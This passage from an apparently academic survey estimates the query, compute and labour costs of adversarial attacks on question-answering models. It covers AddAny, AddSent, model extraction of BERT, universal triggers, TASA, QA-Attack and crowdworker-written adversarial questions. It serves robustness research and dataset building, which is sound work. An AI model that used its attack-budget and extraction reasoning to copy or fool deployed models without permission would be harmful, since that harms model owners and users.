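AddAny needs no labour, but it runs the model for every word it tries: 20 common words and the question's own words at each of ten positions, in up to three passes with one sequence and three with five. For a question of *L* words, the maximum number of queries is therefore

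$$Q = 10 \times (20 + L) \times (3 \times 1 + 3 \times 5) = 180\,(20 + L)$$

SQuAD questions average 11 words, according to Cao and colleagues. At that length, each pass tries 31 candidates at each of 10 positions, which takes 310 queries per sequence. The three passes with one sequence take 930 queries and the three with five take 4,650, so the limit is 5,580 queries per question, or 5.58 million for 1,000 questions. HotpotQA questions average 22 words, which raises the limit to 7,560 queries per question.

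The actual number is lower because AddAny stops as soon as it succeeds. A search that succeeds before the extra sequences start uses at most 930 queries, but a failed search uses its full allowance. On the Match-LSTM ensemble, AddAny failed on at least 11.7% of 1,000 questions, so the failures alone took about 650,000 queries if those questions were of average length. Jia and Liang limited their tests to 1,000 questions because AddAny can use thousands of queries on each.

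AddAny's sequences, unlike AddSent's sentences, have to be regenerated for each model to stay fully effective. Doing this for sixteen models takes at most 89 million queries.

### Paying for the queries once

With model extraction, the number of queries to the victim model stays the same however many examples AddAny generates. Nizar and Kobren made each copy of BERT with as many queries as SQuAD's training set has questions, then ran the search on the copy without querying the victim again.

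Against AddAny's upper limit, extraction breaks even at the 16th example, since 15 direct searches take at most 83,700 queries and 16 take at most 89,280. Early stopping moves this point:

| Average queries per direct search | Examples needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5,580 (the upper limit) | 16 |
| 930 (three passes with one sequence) | 95 |
| 310 (one pass) | 283 |

For 1,000 questions, extraction saves queries unless the average direct search takes fewer than about 88 queries, which is less than three positions' worth of candidates. But the attack is much weaker than a direct search. Extraction also doesn't reduce total computing, because the search still runs on the copy, and AddAny-kBest's stricter stopping rule makes it longer. Extraction makes most sense when queries to the victim cost money or are limited, or when the victim doesn't return probabilities, which makes a direct search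 impossible.

The number of queries needed to copy a model also depends on the victim, and a good copy of a SQuAD 2.0 model would probably need more. Nizar and Kobren mention an attack on translation systems that used roughly three times as many queries, relative to the size of the victim's training data. Tripling the number of queries for SQuAD would move the break-even point from 16 examples to 48.

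AddSent uses fewer queries than extraction up to a much larger scale, about 21,900 examples, which is roughly twice the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set. This assumes five queries per example for AddSent and counts one query to test each of extraction's finished examples.

Finding a universal trigger also takes a fixed amount of computation, but the search runs on a model the attacker controls. Suppose a search with Wallace and colleagues' settings uses batches of 32 examples and a trigger of six words or punctuation marks. The first position gives 20 sequences to test and the other five give 100 each (20 replacements in each of five sequences), so one pass takes 520 × 32 = 16,640 runs of the model. This is about as many as three of AddAny's longest searches, and 20 passes would take no more runs than 60 of those searches. Adding the finished trigger to another passage takes no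 further runs.

Each question type needs its own search, though. The four types that Wallace and colleagues attacked cover 2,455 questions, or 23% of the development set. "What" questions can ask for almost anything, so a single chosen answer would suit few of them. Wallace and colleagues also kept their search settings small because they had limited computing power, and they suspect that larger settings would find stronger triggers.

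### People's time

The best published prices for human-written questions come from Bartolo and colleagues, who paid USD 2.00 for a task in which a worker wrote up to five questions that beat the model. If workers wrote all five, they earned 40 cents per question, and the other figures are as follows:

| Model | Seconds per task | Seconds per question | Pay per hour (USD) | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
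| BiDAF | 551.8 | 110 | 13.05 | 1.7 |
| BERT | 722.4 | 144 | 9.97 | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa | 686.4 | 137 | 10.49 | 2.3 |

The whole project cost about USD 27,000 for 36,000 questions, or 75 cents each. Payments of 40 cents per question account for USD 14,400, so up to USD 12,600 went on everything else, including training, checking and discarded work. The number of available workers also limits how quickly a dataset can grow. When Bartolo and colleagues accepted only workers with the platform's "Master" qualification, the work came in almost 90% more slowly and was not noticeably better.

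Questions against a stronger model can take far longer. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe writing 100 questions against a leading model of the time. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics or language processing. They worked alone, in pairs or all together:

| Writers | Questions that fooled the model | Labour per success | Time on the clock per success |
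|---|---|---|---|
| One | 21 | 25 min 37 s | 25 min 37 s |
| Two | 19 | 46 min 17 s | 23 min 9 s |
| Three | 5 | 1 h 13 min 44 s | 24 min 35 s |

A pair took about as long as one person working alone to produce the same number of questions, so it used nearly twice the labour. Romero Diaz and colleagues say that working in pairs was almost as efficient as working alone, which is true only of elapsed time.

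A single writer needed about eleven times as long as a crowdworker facing RoBERTa. At that rate, 10,000 questions would take almost 4,300 hours. The stronger model probably explains only part of the difference, because the single writers also had to explain each successful question and guess why the model had failed. They also spent some of the time learning. None of their questions succeeded in the first session, but 44%, 50% and 61% did in the next three. This learning time belongs in *F*, so a longer project should have a lower average cost, though 21 successes are too few to estimate that cost.

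The automatic scoring also wasted some of their work. The platform used the same 40% F1 threshold as Bartolo and colleagues, which counted ten of the model's wrong answers as correct. For example, when asked what Eric Fellner was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The correct answer was a sequel to that film, but the model's answer still had an F1 of 0.8. Counting these ten questions as having fooled the model lowers the average labour across all sessions from about 40 minutes to 32.

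### Run times of automated attacks

TASA and QA-Attack need computing time rather than writers. For each word it changes in a distractor, TASA tries 20 random replacements in each of the five sentences it has kept. This takes up to 100 queries per word, or 500 for five words. Rewording the original answer sentence and choosing the false answer add more queries. Cao and colleagues report that TASA was faster than TextFooler and T3 on one V100 data-centre graphics processor, and used fewer queries than TextFooler, but they show the measurements only in a chart.

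QA-Attack queries the model once for each word of the passage, which is about 137 queries for an average SQuAD passage and about 600 for an average NewsQA passage. Testing replacement words adds ten queries.

Li and colleagues give these run times, in seconds per example:

| Dataset | QA-Attack | TASA | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10.61 | 15.82 | 21.37 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 12.38 | 18.25 | 28.38 |
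| NewsQA | 8.32 | 10.72 | 14.74 |
| NarrativeQA | 23.51 | 28.77 | 26.52 |

At these speeds, attacking SQuAD's development set would take QA-Attack about 31 hours and TASA about 46. These figures are probably only a rough guide. NewsQA passages are more than four times as long as SQuAD's, yet QA-Attack reportedly handled them faster, which is hard to explain unless the researchers shortened the passages. They also list 12.75 seconds per SQuAD example for *Trick Me If You Can*, in which people write the trivia questions. That is too little time to write a good question, so it's unclear what they timed.

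### Distractors from language models

A search found no published cost for distractors written by language models, but it is easy to estimate. Suppose a provider charges USD 3 per million input tokens and USD 15 per million output tokens. A prompt with instructions, a few examples, a passage and a question might have 800 tokens, and the distractor might have 50. Each distractor then costs about 0.3 cents, so 1,000 cost about USD 3. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each distractor, 1,000 distractors cost about USD 18.

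At the same prices, a query with a SQuAD passage and question might cost about 0.06 cents, assuming 160 input tokens and 5 output tokens. AddSent's five queries would cost about 0.3 cents, and QA-Attack's 150 would cost about 8 cents. Extraction would cost about USD 49 in total. AddAny would cost at most USD 3.10 per example, or USD 3,100 for 1,000 examples, if a provider offered the probabilities it requires.

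These prices are assumed, and real ones vary widely between models. But they would have to be far higher before a distractor written by a language model cost as much as one written or repaired by people.

### Checking validity

A person still has to confirm that the stated answer is correct, even if a program wrote the example. *F* and *c* don't include this cost for the automated methods. If checking an example costs *k* and a share *v* of the examples are valid, each valid example costs

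$$\frac{c + k}{v}$$

At TASA's validity rate of 79.1%, an evaluator would have to generate and check about 1,264 examples to get 1,000 valid ones. Bartolo and colleagues' human-written questions against RoBERTa had a pass rate of 82.6%, so 1,000 usable questions required about 1,210 written ones and 3,630 answers from validators.

Workers who answered questions under a time limit for *QuALITY* (2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, got USD 2.25 per task plus 20 cents for each correct answer. At that rate, if three people check each adversarial example and answer correctly, the bonuses alone come to 60 cents per example, or USD 600 for 1,000. In the estimate above, a language model could write the same 1,000 distractors for between USD 3 and USD 18. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but when generation is this cheap, nearly all the money goes to checking.

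An evaluator who only needs to estimate the share of invalid examples can check a sample. Reading 100 examples takes the same time whether the method has produced 1,000 or 100,000. If none of the 100 is invalid, the true share could still be as high as about 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.3% would take a sample of about 1,000. Sampling doesn't remove invalid examples from the unread part of the dataset, so anyone who wants a clean dataset still has to check every example.

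Checking takes less work for methods that repeat the same change, such as rewrite rules. A universal trigger adds the same words to every passage, so reading them once is enough to check most cases. The exceptions are questions for which the trigger's target answer happens to be correct, and a program can find most of these by comparing the target with the reference answers.

### New languages and datasets

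There also seem to be no published figures for the cost of adapting these attacks to other languages, but the tools each method uses indicate roughly how much work it would take. AddSent would be among the hardest to adapt. Someone would have to replace WordNet and the English GloVe vectors and parsing software, write roughly 50 new rules, and choose new fake answers. The crowdworkers would also need to know the language well enough to correct grammatical errors in it.

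Moving AddSent to another English dataset takes much less work if the answers are still spans, because the rules stay the same. Jia and Liang also published scripts that run AddSent on any SQuAD system.

AddAny needs only a list of common words in the new language and a model to attack. Extraction also needs ordinary text to draw passages and question words from. A universal trigger needs a new target answer and a new search for each question type. The search uses gradients from a model that works in that language.

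TASA needs about as many language tools as AddSent. It uses software to link pronouns to names, label parts of speech and put synonyms into the right grammatical form, as well as two synonym collections and several pretrained models. For each new dataset, a program must first collect names and words from all the passages.

For the datasets other than SQuAD, Cao and colleagues also had to train new models to check whether a passage still answers its question. They made unanswerable examples with little work by pairing passages with random questions from elsewhere in the dataset. The new models recognised at least 98% of these, compared with 81.8% for the model trained on SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions people wrote to look answerable. A random question usually has nothing to do with the passage, while one of TASA's faulty passages may differ from a valid one by a single badly chosen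 synonym, so the higher score doesn't mean that the new models are better at checking. Making the training data this way saves work but may therefore leave more of the checking to people.

People can write questions in a new language without any of these tools, but the time it takes may depend on the subject. Romero Diaz and colleagues fooled the model with all four of their science questions and five of seven about literature, but only eight of 23 about sports and six of 16 about history. They knew some topics better than others and found passages full of facts and lists harder to use than stories. These samples are small, but if the success rate on a new dataset fell from 70% to 35%, each successful question would take twice as many attempts on average.
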